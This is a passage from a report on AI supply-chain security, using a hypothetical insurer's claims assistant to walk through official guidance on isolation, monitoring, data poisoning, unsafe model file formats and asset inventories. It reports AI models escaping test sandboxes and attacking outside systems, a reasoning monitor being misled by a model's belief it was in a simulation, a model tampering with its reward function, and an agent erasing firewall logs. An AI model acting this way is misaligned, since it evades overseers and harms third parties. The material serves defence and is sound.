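Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models were also partly to blame, because they had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their task recklessly. But it still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic is judging its own conduct, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate. Even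 so, Anthropic's claim about isolation is easy to accept, because every one of these attacks depended on the open connection.

In these tests, the boundary had to keep the AI system from getting out, whereas guidance on separation usually focuses on keeping attackers from getting in. Booth and colleagues include evaluation in the profile's scope, so it applies to test environments, but its guidance on separation is too weak for AI agents with hacking skills. Isolating execution environments from each other is only a consideration, "to the extent feasible", and none of the seven items under PO.5.1 is about testing whether the separation works.

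Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out stricter practices for its outside testers. By default, a cyber security test should run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model's own API. Testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Prompts should give the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

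A correctly configured sandbox can fail too. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, the model hub. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

In October, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices. One is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work after an incident. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

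The insurer's assistant is unlikely to attack anyone, but the same mistake could still hurt the company. A test copy accidentally connected to the live mail server could send settlement offers to real customers. A simple script can guard against this by trying to reach the mail server and an outside website before each test, and blocking the test if either responds.

### Monitoring

Separation does little against someone with a valid password. Task PO.5.3 addresses intruders with stolen credentials and dishonest employees. Booth and colleagues recommend continuous security monitoring of every component that hosts a model or related resources, including APIs, weights, configuration parameters and training datasets. The monitoring tools should raise an alert when activity passes a risk threshold.

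The insurer's monthly routine makes unusual activity fairly easy to define. Training starts on a known date, reads from one archive and writes one new model to the registry. The insurer could set an alert for any training job that starts outside the schedule, any change to the registry without an approved request, and any large transfer out of the store that holds the weights. A research laboratory, where people start hundreds of unplanned experiments a week, would find unusual activity much harder to define.

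Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A team should therefore keep records of network connections and file access, which don't depend on the model's account of events. Anthropic built the monitors and tested them on known incidents, so the results probably overstate how well they would handle new ones.

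People also have to act on the alerts. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in environments and earns rewards for success. Faults in some environments let the model earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged such faults, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

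No attacker caused those faults, but they could change a model's behaviour much as poisoning does, so a team should monitor its pipeline for its own mistakes as well as for intruders. The insurer could require a second person to agree before anyone closes an alert about training, though this only helps if that person has time to review the alert.

### Protecting stored data

Task PS.1.2 deals with attackers who steal training data or alter it after the team collects it. Booth and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring the data's integrity and, if the data isn't public, its confidentiality. The task also covers testing data. Someone who can edit the insurer's tests could remove the ones that a poisoned assistant would fail.

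A team can take a dated, read-only copy of the letters for each training run. The pipeline can compare the copy's hash with the recorded value and stop if they differ. Only the archive's custodians would have permission to add or correct letters, and the data scientists would work from the copy.

Booth and colleagues suggest that teams consider keeping such copies, and they note that reviewing data after the fact can help to find the root cause of a vulnerability. If the assistant starts making strange offers in June, an investigator can examine the exact letters used to train the June version instead of relying on the current archive, which may have changed. The insurer would have to weigh this benefit against its duties to delete personal data.

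A trained model can also leak its training data, so protecting the archive isn't enough. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking which models learned from sensitive data and deciding whether to limit their use to people already allowed to see that data. If the insurer trains one assistant on both medical and motor claims, a clerk in the motor department might get medical details from it. Training an assistant for each type of claim would cost more but would keep the existing limits on who can see the files.

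### Protecting weights and reward models

Task PS.1.3 protects weights against theft and tampering. Booth and colleagues recommend storing weights apart from the training data, limiting access to them and monitoring them continuously. They also list stronger measures to apply in proportion to risk: encryption, hashes, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, and air-gapped environments, which have no network connection.

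The related task PS.1.1 recommends allowing only indirect access to weights. At the insurer, engineers would send test emails to an internal service and read its replies, and only that service's account could open the weights file. Exporting the file would need approval from two people. An intruder with a single engineer's password could then query the model but not copy it. The intruder might still try to reconstruct the model from its answers, but limiting how much people can use the model during development, as PO.5.1 recommends, would slow that down.

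An air gap is practical for a backup copy but not for an assistant that has to answer email. Less drastic measures can still be expensive for companies with very valuable weights. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. The wider effort temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic hasn't published figures on attempted thefts, so outsiders can't tell how much protection it gained. The insurer could copy the default block on outbound traffic at a far lower cost, since its training job doesn't need to contact the internet.

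Booth and colleagues also recommend storing reward models separately from AI models and data. A reward model scores another model's outputs during training, and that model learns to produce whatever scores well. The insurer would have a reward model if its clerks rated draft replies and it trained a second model to predict their ratings. An attacker who altered the reward model to favour generous settlements could change the assistant without changing any of the letters.

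Booth and colleagues don't explain this recommendation, but the likely reason is that with separate storage, an attacker has to break into more than one place. The insurer could keep the reward model under a separate account, where the training job can request scores but can't change the model.

Separate storage may also restrain the model in training. Anthropic deliberately trained an experimental model on tasks that rewarded cheating. In cyber security simulations, the resulting model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, the rule that determines its score. No publicly available model that Anthropic put through the same simulations misbehaved to the same degree. Reward tampering is therefore a foreseeable risk for developers of capable agents, but a remote one for an insurer with a letter-writing assistant.

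### Checking data before training

Secure storage doesn't fix data that was already bad when it arrived. The forged letters in the insurer's archive might be years old, and a read-only copy would preserve them. Practice PW.3 therefore calls for checking training, testing and fine-tuning data before use. Booth and colleagues list methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and suggest that people examine the data too.

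The best checks compare the data with something the attacker doesn't control. The insurer could check each letter against its payment records, where a forged letter granting a generous settlement would have no matching payment. Searching for odd phrases is less reliable because the forger chooses the wording. Many teams have no such records to check against. A company that trains on web text, for example, has to judge most of it by its content.

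In late 2026, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data could pass a screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaved in harmful ways. They describe the experiment as deliberately one-sided, because the attacker could practise against the screen. Outsiders seldom have that advantage, unless a company uses a publicly available screening tool. The result is a good reason to keep the details of a screen private and to notice when one source keeps resubmitting rejected data. Screening is only one of several defences at Anthropic, and the experiment didn't test the others.

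Better screening of each dataset might not prevent every backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a hidden backdoor when combined with certain clean data in the training set. In one experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers in the presence of the signal from 6.7% to 15.7%. In another, which used a harmless trait, the rate rose from zero to 72%.

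If Clarke and colleagues are right, a team can't rely on a large amount of clean data to protect against poisoning, although engineers have generally expected extra clean data to dilute the poison or at worst make no difference. The team also can't clear a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone and finding nothing wrong. The researchers used small models, the largest with about eight billion weights, so it is unknown how strong the effect is in the biggest commercial models.

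The insurer might therefore check this month's letters and a purchased set of sample replies, find nothing wrong with either, and still get a backdoor when it trains on both. The most readily available remedy is to test the model trained on the full mixture. Booth and colleagues already recommend retesting whenever a team retrains a model or adds a data source. But a test will usually miss a backdoor unless it happens to include the signal that triggers it, so the insurer should also record which datasets went into each version of the model.

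Task PW.3.3 recommends adding hostile examples to the training and testing data. The insurer could include emails with hidden instructions, paired with replies that ignore them. This may teach the assistant to resist similar attacks, but it does little against poisoned data that nobody has recognised. Booth and colleagues want controls on the use of hostile examples because the examples are themselves dangerous.

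Task PW.3.2 is to track the provenance of all this data where the team knows it, and to document which data has no known origin. Provenance is especially important for text that another model wrote. Research published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that a model can pick up traits from such text even when the text has no visible connection to those traits, though only if both models share the same base model. A reviewer can't detect the traits by reading the text, but the team could at least recognize the risk from a record of which model wrote it.

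Booth and colleagues give analysing data a high priority and tracking its provenance a medium one. The 2026 results are a reason to rate provenance at least as highly, since content alone can mislead both people and automated screens. However, even a trusted supplier may unknowingly pass on poisoned data. Screening is still worthwhile against careless attackers and honest mistakes, and it costs little to run.

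### Documenting what nobody can trace

Even a team that follows all of this advice won't be able to trace everything that shaped its weights, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. They advise organisations to apply secure practices fully where they can, for instance to the source code that defines a model's architecture, to apply them as far as possible elsewhere, and to document the parts that the practices don't cover.

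The insurer's list of gaps might include the base model, whose maker never disclosed the original training data, and letters from before a change of computer system, for which there is no record of who could edit them. If researchers later discovered poisoned data in a popular public dataset, the insurer could see at once from the list that it can't rule out exposure through the base model, and could begin testing for it. Without the list, somebody might check only the company's own datasets, find no match and wrongly close the case.

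This advice is honest but undemanding. Booth and colleagues set no format for the record and no limit on how much a team may leave uncovered, so a team could list nearly everything as a gap and still claim to have followed them. A useful entry would record what is missing and why, who accepted the risk, and any test or restriction that makes up for the gap. For example, a team might check the undocumented letters against old payment records.

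The recommendation to document the entire training process falls under PS.3.1, a low-priority task, with a note that models may need to go into the organisation's asset inventory. The low rating makes sense for software that a team can rebuild from source code, but it is hard to defend for a model, because weights are difficult to trace and nobody can reliably reconstruct the training record years later.

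Incomplete records hindered Anthropic's investigation. Its first search for test runs with internet access missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Staff found them only in August, while gathering material for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other case of similar severity. With a reliable list of which test environments could reach the internet, investigators would probably have found the missing transcripts much sooner.

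## What changes when the model comes from someone else?

NIST's advice on protecting data and weights works best for a team that trains its own model. The insurer does only part of the training, since it downloads a base model and fine-tunes it on claims letters. It could also have trained a model from scratch, or rented one by sending each email through an API to another company's computers. The table shows who can carry out the main security duties in each case.

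| Duty | Training a model | Adapting a downloaded model | Renting through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the system on its intended task | Team | Team | Team |
| Limit the system's permissions | Team | Team | Team |
| Check the original training data | Team | Nobody downstream | Nobody downstream |
| Document the training | Team | Supplier for the base model, team for the fine-tuning | Supplier |
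| Check the model file before loading it | Team | Team | Supplier |
| Keep the version fixed | Team | Team | Supplier |
| Protect the weights | Team | Team, for its own copy | Supplier |
| Correct a flaw in the original model | Team | Supplier, but the team must install the new version | Supplier |
| Protect customers' data that the model processes | Team | Team | Supplier, once the data arrives |
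| Prove that the weights contain no backdoor | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The insurer couldn't read through all the text used to train a large language model, even though some publishers release it, and it couldn't remove a forged document from a model that has already learned from it. Training a model from scratch would solve this problem but would cost far more than an insurer would spend on answering letters. Realistically, it can either adapt an existing model, which keeps the letters in-house but means handling files from strangers, or rent one, which avoids those files but sends the letters outside the company.

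### Why loading a model can run code

A running model exists in memory as linked objects, such as layers, settings and large arrays of weights. Serialisation converts these objects into bytes that a program can save as a file, and loading the file rebuilds them. Some formats store only data in a fixed layout, while others store instructions for rebuilding the objects, and the loading program carries out those instructions.

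Pickle, a format built into the Python programming language, stores instructions. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that Python reads them in order when it opens the file. Some instructions import a function by name, and others call that function with arguments from the same file. This lets pickle save almost any Python object, including the custom parts of an unusual model. But the file's author can also choose which functions run on the computer that opens the file, including one that executes system commands.

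For this reason, PyTorch's *Security Policy* treats running an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code. PyTorch is a widely used machine-learning library that has long used pickle to save models.

Only a minority of popular new models still use pickle, but some of those are very widely downloaded. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories less than about a year old with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). One of these had 7.2 million monthly downloads. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so the insurer can't avoid the format just by sticking to well-known names.

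### What safer formats prevent

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle for storing weights. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a file consists of a simple text header and raw numerical data, with nothing to execute. The header can't exceed 100 MB, which stops a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory. The format also forbids gaps in the data. The documentation on docs.rs says this prevents polyglot files. These are valid in two formats at once, so they could look harmless to one program and run code in another.

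Safetensors has become a common choice for sharing models. Hugging Face handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) calls it a de facto standard for models with downloadable weights. The Linux Foundation is promoting its own project, but its description fits the low share of pickle that Qin and colleagues found.

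The format doesn't make the model itself trustworthy. The software that loads the file doesn't check whether the weights are good, so a poisoned model loads normally. The format also doesn't show who made the file. Verifying that requires a digital signature.

A weights file is also only part of a model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that weights-only formats shift the need for trust to the code that defines the model's architecture. For a common architecture, that code is already in the library the insurer uses. An unusual model may come with its own code, which Hugging Face's Transformers library can download and run if the user sets an option to trust it. The insurer should leave that option off unless someone has reviewed the code and saved the reviewed copy.

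Formats that try to store a whole model as data are harder to secure. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, two tools advertised as safer ways to load models. Both describe a model's structure in JSON, a plain-text data format. Each flaw allowed a model file to run code. Four arose because the tools didn't check the text well enough when converting it back into working functions, and the other two because the tools still accepted older formats without applying the same protections. The maintainers have fixed the flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat Keras's "safe mode" as a security boundary. The researchers didn't test safetensors, a much simpler format that gives an attacker less to exploit.

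Teams that have to open a pickle file can use a restricted loader, which permits only a short list of harmless operations. PyTorch's version is a setting called "weights_only". PyTorch's developers consider it secure as far as they know, but more exposed to attack than safetensors. In January 2026, OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) described a flaw that let a crafted file corrupt the computer's memory even with the setting on, and rated its severity 8.8 out of 10. A restricted loader therefore needs prompt security updates, like any other software.

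Restricted loaders also reject some harmless models. Qin and colleagues report that one such loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. Of those 51, 36 were from the YOLO family. An engineer with a deadline may respond by turning the protection off. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) attributes the low adoption of safer loading options to compatibility concerns.

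The insurer can avoid most of this trouble by choosing a safetensors version wherever the publisher offers one. If there is only a pickle file, an engineer can open it once on an isolated machine that holds nothing worth stealing, so that any hidden code runs there. The engineer can then save the weights as safetensors and move only the new file to the company's network.

### What scanning and sandboxing add

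In their guidelines, NCSC and CISA advise teams to treat third-party models and weights as untrusted code, and to scan and isolate them on import. A scanner checks a file for suspicious content without running it, while isolating the file in a sandbox limits the damage if it turns out to be malicious.

Most pickle scanners list the functions a file would import and compare them with lists of safe and dangerous ones. But harmless models sometimes import the same functions as malicious ones. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues. Of the 8,859 files in their survey with a valid Hugging Face scan result, 2,998 were labeled "caution" and only 21 "unsafe". A team that investigated every warning would have had to check about a third of the files.

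*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three other scanners on artificial files with known contents, grouped into 70 malicious and 65 harmless families. ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it gave one for only 67 of the 135 families. ModelAudit caught every malicious family but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Fickling flagged all 50 harmless families it could judge.

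The files that ModelAudit and Fickling wrongly flagged were harmless, but they did contain constructs that could run code. If the insurer's policy is to refuse any model file that can run code, it would want these warnings. Missing verdicts are more dangerous than these false alarms, because a busy engineer could mistake no result for a clean one. ModelScan gave no verdict on 48 of the malicious families, and both of the other scanners flagged all 48. It therefore makes sense to run a second scanner whenever the first fails to finish, and to block the file if neither gives a verdict.

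Labels on a model hub can cause the same mistake. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited the flaws they had found. Two files in the Skops format received the final label "Safe" because none of the hub's scanners supported that format. In the researchers' survey of 53 people who had shared or loaded models, 39 said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners. Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan isn't foolproof and that users remain responsible for checking.

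Researchers are developing better scanners. DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, follows what a pickle file would do with each function instead of just noting the function's name. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The same researchers built the benchmark, so DITTO may do worse against attackers who have studied it. No scanner of this type can rule out a backdoor in the weights, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge.

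A sandbox protects the insurer when the scanner misses something. The machine that first opens a downloaded model should store no passwords and have no access to the claims archive or the internet. PyTorch suggests running untrusted models in a container or virtual machine. A virtual machine is usually safer, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. PyTorch's documentation for TorchServe, a tool for running models, warns that loading an untrusted model inside a container doesn't guarantee isolation.

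PyTorch also advises against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model, even in a sandbox. The insurer's assistant must read confidential claims to be useful, so the sandbox can only be a stage in vetting the model. Engineers could test it there on invented letters, then decide whether the publisher, the documentation and the test results justify giving it real ones. PyTorch adds that trust in a model is a matter of degree, so the insurer should keep limiting the assistant's permissions after it goes live.

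### Renting a model

If the insurer rents a model, it avoids the danger of a malicious file because it never loads one, but it has to send its customers' emails to another company. NCSC and CISA recommend appropriate controls on such data, such as making users log in and confirm before they send anything that might be sensitive.

Confirmation works for a clerk who pastes a letter into a chat window, but not for an assistant that answers email overnight. For the assistant, the insurer could put a small program between its systems and the API to remove names and policy numbers, hold back medical claims and record what it sends. Even without a name, the details of an unusual accident may be enough to identify the customer.

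Once the data has left, the insurer depends on the supplier. ETSI requires an external developer to tell the system operator how it will use, access and store users' data, including whether it will retrain on the data or let employees read it. The insurer usually can't check the answer, so it should write the answer into the contract, along with a deletion date.

The supplier also controls when the model changes. With version pinning, each request names an exact model version instead of accepting the latest one, so the insurer's test results stay relevant until it decides to switch versions. This works only if the supplier offers versioned APIs, which ETSI recommends but doesn't require. A supplier can also retire an old version, or change the filters and hidden instructions around a model without changing its name. The insurer can check a downloaded file against its recorded hash, but for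 a rented model it has to trust the supplier that the version is the same.

ETSI's provisions require system operators to tell end-users before updating a model, but the only updates they explicitly require developers to tell operators about are security updates. If the supplier replaces the model for another reason without telling the insurer, the insurer can't warn its clerks in time. The insurer can address this by adding a contract term that requires notice of every model change, if the supplier agrees.

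There seem to be no published figures on how often suppliers change their models unannounced. The insurer can watch for changes by sending the model the same few hundred invented emails every week. The wording of the replies will vary even if the model hasn't changed, so the insurer should compare counts, such as how often the assistant offers a settlement or obeys a hidden instruction. A sudden jump would be a reason to call the supplier and have clerks check every reply in the meantime.

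NCSC and CISA also want organisations to be ready to switch to another solution for critical systems if a supplier no longer meets their security criteria. Having an account with a second supplier isn't enough, because prompts that work well with one model may work badly with another, and a customer who has fine-tuned a rented model usually can't move it to another supplier. The insurer should therefore keep its prompts, test emails and training examples in its own systems, and test the replacement in advance.

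A replacement supplier needs the same vetting as the first and may receive the same confidential data. It may also resell the first supplier's model, in which case switching achieves little. For an insurer, the best fallback may be a set of letter templates and enough clerks to use them for a week. Claims would take longer, but no new company would see the data.

### What the guidance asks of buyers

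NCSC and CISA expect an organisation to carry out due diligence on a supplier's security before depending on that supplier. They expect the same for outside software libraries, including a check that a library has controls against loading untrusted models. Suppliers should meet the standards the organisation already applies to other software. If a supplier can't, the organisation should follow its existing risk policy, which might mean refusing the product or asking a senior manager to accept the risk.

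ETSI requires due diligence on both external components and external providers. It only recommends that the buyer ensure the provider follows the standard, which is realistic because a medium-sized insurer, for example, can't send auditors to one of the largest AI companies. The insurer can still ask for an SBOM, the results of independent security tests and a commitment to report incidents within a fixed time, and treat a refusal as a reason to consider other providers.

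Due diligence is harder still when the supplier is a stranger on a model hub. For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software. To verify a base model, 40% of the users relied on information from the platform, such as the tags and model cards that publishers write, and about 15% audited the model manually or inspected its weights.

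Principle 7 of the European Standard, on the supply chain, allows a system operator to use a model that is poorly documented or poorly secured, but the operator must justify the decision in writing. ETSI's example of a justification is that no other supplier was available. Developers and operators must also assess the component's risks and put controls in place to mitigate them, and operators must share the documentation with end-users.

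The written justification is useful mainly because it requires someone to make the decision openly. If the insurer's base model later proves to be poisoned, the document will record what the company knew and which controls it chose. But ETSI doesn't define "well-documented", and a team in a hurry can easily write that there was no alternative. The assessment and the controls do more to protect customers than the justification does. For example, an insurer that knows nothing about its base model's training data could require a clerk to approve every settlement offer.

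Principle 7 also requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. A good reason not to rely on the publisher's results is that 42% of users surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues listed performance below the publisher's claims among their top three concerns. ETSI doesn't say which evaluations to repeat. The insurer would learn little from repeating a general knowledge test, and much more from testing the model on the kinds of claims the insurer handles and on emails with hidden instructions. These tests are all unlikely to trigger a well-hidden backdoor.

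### Who should answer for security downstream?

NCSC and CISA place the main responsibility on providers, because users further down the supply chain usually can't judge the risks. Those users include companies that build another firm's model into their own product.

The argument for making the supplier responsible for security is convincing when the supplier sells access to a model. Nobody else can check the training data, and one repair by the supplier protects every customer. The supplier also earns money that can pay for the work. If each customer had to protect itself, thousands of companies would repeat the same tests with less information.

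The argument is weaker for someone who publishes a model for free. A volunteer doesn't know who has downloaded the files, can't force anyone to install a corrected version and has no income from the model to pay for support. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 22% of publishers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. Nearly two-thirds said that time pressure often or always prevented complete documentation, while about 13% said the same of competitive concerns. Only about 7% of invited publishers took part, and the most overworked may well have ignored the invitation, so the real problem could be worse.

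The ETSI standard notes that some of its provisions for developers are "less applicable" to AI systems involving open-source models, but it doesn't list those provisions. A later provision refers readers to the clause on infrastructure for the rules on open source, but that clause never mentions open source. The standard therefore gives publishers little help in working out which duties still apply.

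The allowance is also too broad, because it depends on how a model is released and not on who releases it. IBM and NVIDIA publish open models too, and they can afford security staff. Basing the duties on their cost and the publisher's resources would make more sense. Almost anyone can save weights as safetensors, publish a hash and list the known sources of the training data. Independent security testing and timely fixes are reasonable demands on a large company, but would probably lead many volunteers to stop publishing.

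Any exemption leaves risks for someone else to manage. A software firm that fine-tunes a free model and sells it to insurers should be responsible to them for the whole product, even though it can't inspect the original training data. The firm chose the model, earns the revenue, and can test the result or pick a better-documented base model. Voluntary care by users is not enough. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found references to publicly flagged models in more than 5,000 open-source repositories.

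Model hubs could also do some of this work. When Ajibode and colleagues asked users what would improve the supply chain, a mandatory template for model cards was among their top choices. A hub could refuse to publish a model until its publisher names the base model and states where the training data came from, or says plainly that they don't know. This would take a volunteer a few minutes and give the insurer something to record.

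## What belongs in an inventory of AI assets?

The insurer needs to record more than the base model. Its claims assistant also depends on a dataset, a prompt, several pieces of software and at least one outside company, and a fault in any of them could cause an incident. The official documents all say that teams should keep track of such things, but they differ on what counts as an asset, and the firmest requirement does not list the assets to track.

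### What the documents count as assets

NCSC and CISA list models, data (including user feedback), prompts, software, documentation, logs and assessments as assets. They want a team to recognise which assets represent a significant investment and which would help an attacker who gained access to them. An asset can help an attacker even if it was a small investment. The insurer's system prompt took an afternoon to write, but an attacker who reads it learns which instructions to get around.

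Both agencies also want teams to manage AI-generated content according to how sensitive the content and its inputs are. A draft reply that summarises a medical report is as confidential as the report, so the folder of saved drafts belongs in the record too. In the guidelines, the agencies ask a team to know where its assets are and to have accepted the risks. They don't explicitly ask for an inventory, but it is hard to do both from memory for more than a handful of assets.

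The ETSI standard requires organisations in any of the three main roles to keep "a comprehensive inventory of their assets" and record how the assets depend on and connect to each other. But it never defines an asset or specifies what to record about one, so if an insurer listed only its models, an assessor would have little to cite against it except the word "comprehensive". Readers have to infer what belongs in the inventory from other provisions. Developers must keep an audit trail that covers models, datasets and prompts, and must release hashes for any model components they share. Their documentation of training data should give at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection.

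The word "their" matters when several organisations are involved. If the insurer had bought its assistant, the software firm would list the weights and the training data, while the insurer would list the assistant, its connections and its own letters. Neither inventory would cover the whole system. The insurer's entry must include the name and exact version of the firm's product, so that someone can match the two inventories.

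NIST's companion to the SSDF mentions inventories only in its note to the low-priority task on archiving releases, where it suggests that models may need to be added "at this time". That is late for a first entry, because a model is worth stealing as soon as training ends, and the dataset even earlier. The document's high-priority tasks include securing models, weights, pipelines and reward models, and checking every acquired component, including adaptation layers, which are small sets of added weights that adjust a base model. Nobody can complete these tasks without some kind of list, so NIST has in effect given the inventory a lower priority than the tasks that depend on it.

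NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* recommends that inventories include models, APIs, keys, agents and data, along with their integrations and permissions. This advice appears only in the column on using AI for cyber defence. For securing AI systems in general, the draft refers readers to standard practices. It makes sense to apply the list to all AI systems, because an insurer has as much reason to record what its claims assistant is permitted to do as what an intrusion detector is permitted to do. The wording may still change, since the project's web page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" in November 2026.

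For securing AI systems, NIST gives data inventories a higher priority than software inventories. It wants them to cover the conditions attached to the data, such as consent and use agreements, and any changes that a program makes in memory during training. For example, the insurer's training script might remove names and drop duplicate letters without saving the result. The hash of the stored letters then wouldn't match the text that the model learned from, and an investigator could reconstruct that text only if the inventory recorded which version of the script ran.

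A workable rule is to list anything that could change the AI system's behaviour or help someone attack or investigate it. Ordinary laptops and network equipment can stay in the company's general inventory, with a link wherever the AI system depends on them.

### Why logs and test results count

Teams easily leave logs and test results out of an inventory because these are by-products of other work. NCSC and CISA want teams to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of logs. Integrity matters because an intruder who can edit the logs can remove the evidence of a break-in.

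In May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre [ASD's ACSC], 2026). It describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent install patches and gives it broad permission to write files. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. If the company's inventory had listed who could change each log, a reviewer might have noticed that the patching agent could change the firewall logs.

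Whether logs are available for an investigation depends mostly on how long the company keeps them. If the insurer deletes its logs after 90 days and discovers a hidden instruction after four months, the logs it needs to investigate will be gone. Each store of logs needs only one entry in the inventory, which should include how long the company keeps them.

A test result is useful only if people know which version of the model was tested. If the inventory links each monthly model to its test report, a manager can see that nobody has tested the December model. The test emails also need an entry, because if they end up in the training data, the assistant will do well on them without having improved.

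### Four records that people confuse

| Record | Question | Scope | Usual author |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of AI uses | Where do we use AI, and for what? | One organisation, by purpose | Managers |
| Asset inventory | What do we have, where is it, who is responsible for it and what does it depend on? | One organisation, by asset | The teams that own the assets |
| SBOM | What is inside this release? | One release of one product | The product's developer |
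| Model card | What is this model for, how did its makers train and test it, and what are its limits? | One model | The model's publisher |

A board that asks for an AI inventory may receive a list of uses, such as answering claims and detecting fraud, with the manager responsible for each. Some governments publish similar lists. Such a list is enough to decide which uses need legal review. But if the security team learns that a base model is malicious, the list won't show which uses depend on that model, and there may be several.

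An SBOM has the opposite limitation. It shows what went into a release but not where copies of that release are running, and an attacker may find an old copy on a forgotten test server. Developers give SBOMs to customers, but a company should keep its asset inventory private because an intruder could use it to find targets. When the insurer buys a product that comes with an SBOM, it can attach the SBOM to the product's entry in the inventory.

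NCSC and CISA recommend software bills of materials (SBOMs), model cards and data cards (the equivalent for datasets) for structuring documentation, which they treat separately from tracking assets. A publisher writes a model card without knowing who will download the model or how they will change it. If an insurer fine-tunes a model on claims letters, for example, the publisher's card can't mention those letters, so the insurer needs to write a second card for its version. It should also keep the publisher's test scores separate from results it has confirmed itself.

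The four records are most useful when they share identifiers. If the inventory, the SBOM and the model card all contain the model's hash, an engineer can tell whether "claims-model-final" and "claims-model-v2" are the same file.

### The claims assistant as an example

Suppose the insurer's assistant is at its November 2026 version. It has a fine-tuned base model and a system prompt, and it now also has a document index that it searches to answer questions about cover. The index holds passages from the insurer's policy documents, which a smaller "embedding" model has converted into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. The assistant also has one tool that looks up a customer's claim and another that sends email. It calls another company's translation API for letters in foreign languages.

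The table shows the main entries, including the fine-tuned model that results from training. The details are invented, and only the first four characters of each hash appear.

| Asset | Owner | Location | Version | Hash | Sensitivity | Source | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Head of data science | Model registry | 2.1 | 7c1e | Public | Model hub, 3 March 2026 | Original training data (unknown) |
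| Fine-tuning dataset | Claims records manager | Read-only training store | November 2026 | b40d | Confidential | Claims archive | Claims archive, translation API |
| Fine-tuned model | Head of data science | Model registry | November 2026 | e92a | Confidential | Training run, 2 November 2026 | Base model, fine-tuning dataset |
| Document index | Policy wording manager | Search server | 14 | 58f7 | Internal | Policy documents | Policy documents, embedding model |
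| System prompt | Claims operations manager | Code repository | 31 | 03bb | Internal | Insurer's staff | None |
| Claims lookup tool | Head of software | Application server | 4.2 | a6d1 | Confidential | Insurer's developers | Claims database |
| Email tool | Head of software | Application server | 1.9 | 2f08 | Confidential | Insurer's developers | Mail server |
| Translation API | Claims operations manager | Supplier's servers | 2026-09 | None | Confidential | Translation company | Supplier's model (unknown) |

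The last column can be drawn as a graph, in which each item depends on the items indented beneath it:

```
Claims assistant
├── Fine-tuned model
│   ├── Base model
│   │   └── Original training data (unknown)
│   └── Fine-tuning dataset
│       ├── Claims archive
│       └── Translation API (same asset as below)
├── Document index
│   ├── Policy documents
│   └── Embedding model
├── System prompt
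├── Claims lookup tool
│   └── Claims database
├── Email tool
│   └── Mail server
└── Translation API
    └── Supplier's model (unknown)
```

The translation API appears twice in the graph because the insurer also used it to translate a few hundred foreign letters before training. If the translation company reports a break-in, switching off the live connection won't be enough, since bad translations may already have influenced the model's weights. The insurer would probably miss this without the graph.

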